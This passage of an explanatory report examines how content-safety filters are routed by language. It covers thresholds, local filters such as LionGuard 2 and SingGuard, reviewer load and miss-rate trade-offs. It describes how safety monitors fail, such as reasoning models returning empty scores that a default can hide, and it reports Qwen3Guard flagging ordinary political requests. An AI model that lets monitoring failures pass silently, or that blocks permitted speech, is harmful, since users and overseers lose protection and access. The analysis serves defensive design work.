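| 0.9 | 35% | 3% | 62% | 115 | 9.7% |
| Always use default | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 | 14.0% |

Each increase in the threshold prevents fewer misses than the one before and causes more false alarms. Going from no threshold to 0.5 prevents 50 misses, with about 160 false alarms for each miss prevented. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents 25 more, with about 1,240 false alarms for each. A builder willing to accept 500 false alarms to stop one harmful message would therefore choose 0.7.

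The default also has to cover filters that return nothing. Leong found that three reasoning models used as safety monitors, including OpenAI's o3, gave no valid scores in 100 attempts each when limited to 16 tokens, because they used them all before answering. A program that turns an empty answer into a default score can hide this failure, so Leong recommends counting empty answers as failures and never as evidence that a text is safe.

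SingGuard applies a similar threshold to its verdict. It first labels a message "safe" or "unsafe", then calculates its confidence by dividing the probability of that label by the combined probability of both labels. If the confidence is too low, it checks the message against the rules one by one. This hybrid mode takes 0.67 seconds per example, compared with 7.28 for a slow mode that always does this check and 0.43 for a fast mode that never does. In a test of whether SingGuard followed changing rules, the hybrid mode achieved about 85% of the slow mode's improvement over the fast mode. But the developers warn that the confidence score may be unreliable on unfamiliar text, which could include a new dialect.

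### Local filters and local rules

The strongest argument for a router is that it gives some users a filter built for them. On Singlish, Tan and colleagues' Singapore filter, LionGuard 2, had an F1 of 88.1, while the best competing filter scored 69.6. Most of this advantage came from training on local text. Training only on Singaporean comments gave an average F1 of 80.3 on the team's tests, compared with 45.3 for training only on public English datasets. Developers can also add new slang quickly, because retraining the filter takes under two minutes.

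A local filter isn't the best choice for every local language. In Tamil, LionGuard 2 scored 66.6, behind Google's Model Armor at 73.4 and Llama Guard 4 at 73.0. If a Singaporean service sent all its messages to LionGuard 2, its Tamil speakers would get weaker protection than some general filters provide.

LionGuard 2 did less well in other teams' tests. In *SEA-Guard* (2026), written by the developers of a rival filter for Southeast Asia, it flagged 34.4% of harmless texts on average across eight languages. The smallest rival flagged 24.4% and had a higher F1 score (79.5 against 60.5). In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), LionGuard 2 scored 89.7 on cases about Indonesia but 44.4 on cases about Singapore. The Singapore cases may have been in Tamil, which would help explain the low score, so the result isn't clear evidence about Singlish.

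Some of these disagreements may be about rules rather than accuracy. Foo and Khoo (2024) chose the harm categories for the first version of *LionGuard* by combining categories from OpenAI, Google's Jigsaw and Meta with two Singaporean codes of practice for online content. A local filter can therefore include both knowledge of a language and a view of what is acceptable in a particular country.

A router that chooses this filter by language applies both at once. A student from Singapore who writes Singlish in London would get Singapore's rules, while an American tourist who writes standard English in Singapore wouldn't. Developers of Singaporean government services currently make this choice by turning the filter on for their own applications. On a global chatbot, the company, a national regulator and the user could all have reasons to want to make it.

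This question matters especially for political speech. Qwen3Guard's categories include "politically sensitive topics", and Chu and colleagues found that the model flagged ordinary political requests from Taiwan. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) lists censorship and surveillance among the risks of using a filter under unsuitable policies.

Builders can now set a filter's rules independently of the message's language. SingGuard and Nvidia's filter both accept written rules along with each message, so a service could choose rules by country and use the same filter for every language. This doesn't work reliably yet. When a new rule banned something that SingGuard's usual rules allowed, even its slow mode applied the ban in only 57% of cases.

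### Reviewers, notices and appeals

SingGuard's developers want human review when the stakes are high, and *Safety Reconstructed* recommends it for high-impact decisions. But people can't review every uncertain message. At a threshold of 0.7 in the table above, the default would handle about 320,000 messages out of a million. If one person can read 500 a day, reviewing them all in a day would take 640 people. Running the filters first and escalating only the messages on which their results differ would leave far fewer to review.

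Reviewers also need a quick way to report that a message is in a language they don't understand. The message could then go to someone else, and the builder would get a corrected label without extra labeling work. A moderator like Bereket Tsegay, whose queue included videos in dozens of African languages, would no longer have to guess from the pictures.

Users can correct mistakes too, if they know about them. Anthropic's visible fallbacks show users that another model has answered. Similarly, a service that blocks a message could tell the user that it identified the language as Dutch, and let them choose Swiss German instead. To prevent abuse, the service should then give a reviewer the German filter's result as additional evidence rather than lift the block automatically.

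The service should also route each appeal afresh, because reusing a wrong language label may send it to another reviewer who can't read the message. Appeals correct only false alarms, since nobody appeals when a threat gets through. People who receive threats therefore need an easy way to report them.

### When is a router worth keeping?

Builders have less reason than they once did to accept routing errors to save time, because some multilingual filters are now fast. A fastText detector takes tens of microseconds, according to Patel, while the filters in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) took between 0.04 and 3.7 seconds, so sending easy messages to a fast filter can save a lot of time. But Nvidia's multilingual filter checks a short text in about 33 milliseconds on a powerful processor, and *Opir* (2026) describes small multilingual filters built on models chosen to run in under 10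 milliseconds.

Local expertise is still a good reason to route if the detector is accurate enough. Let m<sub>r</sub>, m<sub>w</sub> and m<sub>s</sub> be the miss rates of the right filter, the wrong filter and a single multilingual filter. The router misses fewer harmful messages as long as the share it sends to the wrong filter is below

(m<sub>s</sub> − m<sub>r</sub>) / (m<sub>w</sub> − m<sub>r</sub>)

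If these rates are 10%, 60% and 20%, the limit is (20 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 20%. A detector could easily stay under that limit for standard text and exceed it for mixed text.

A builder can also combine the two designs by running both the multilingual filter and the filter that the router chooses on every message. The table below compares the options when 80% of messages are in standard language and 20% are mixed or in dialect. The detector mislabels 5% of the standard messages and 60% of the others. The multilingual filter flags 3% of harmless messages. As before, the right filter flags 2% of them and the wrong filter flags 12%.

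| Design | Missed, standard | Missed, mixed or dialect | Missed, all | Harmless flagged, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router chooses one filter | 12.5% | 40% | 18% | 3.6% |
| One multilingual filter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0% |
| Multilingual filter plus the router's choice | At most 10.5% | At most 16% | At most 11.6% | At most 6.6% |

The router alone beats the multilingual filter on average but misses twice as many harmful messages in mixed language or dialect. The combined design does better for both groups because a wrong route removes only the extra help from the right local filter and leaves the basic protection in place. However, the service may flag about twice as many harmless messages.

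These results depend on how well the multilingual filter handles mixed and dialect messages. If it missed 50% of them instead of 20%, the combined design could miss up to 34%, which is not much better than the router alone.
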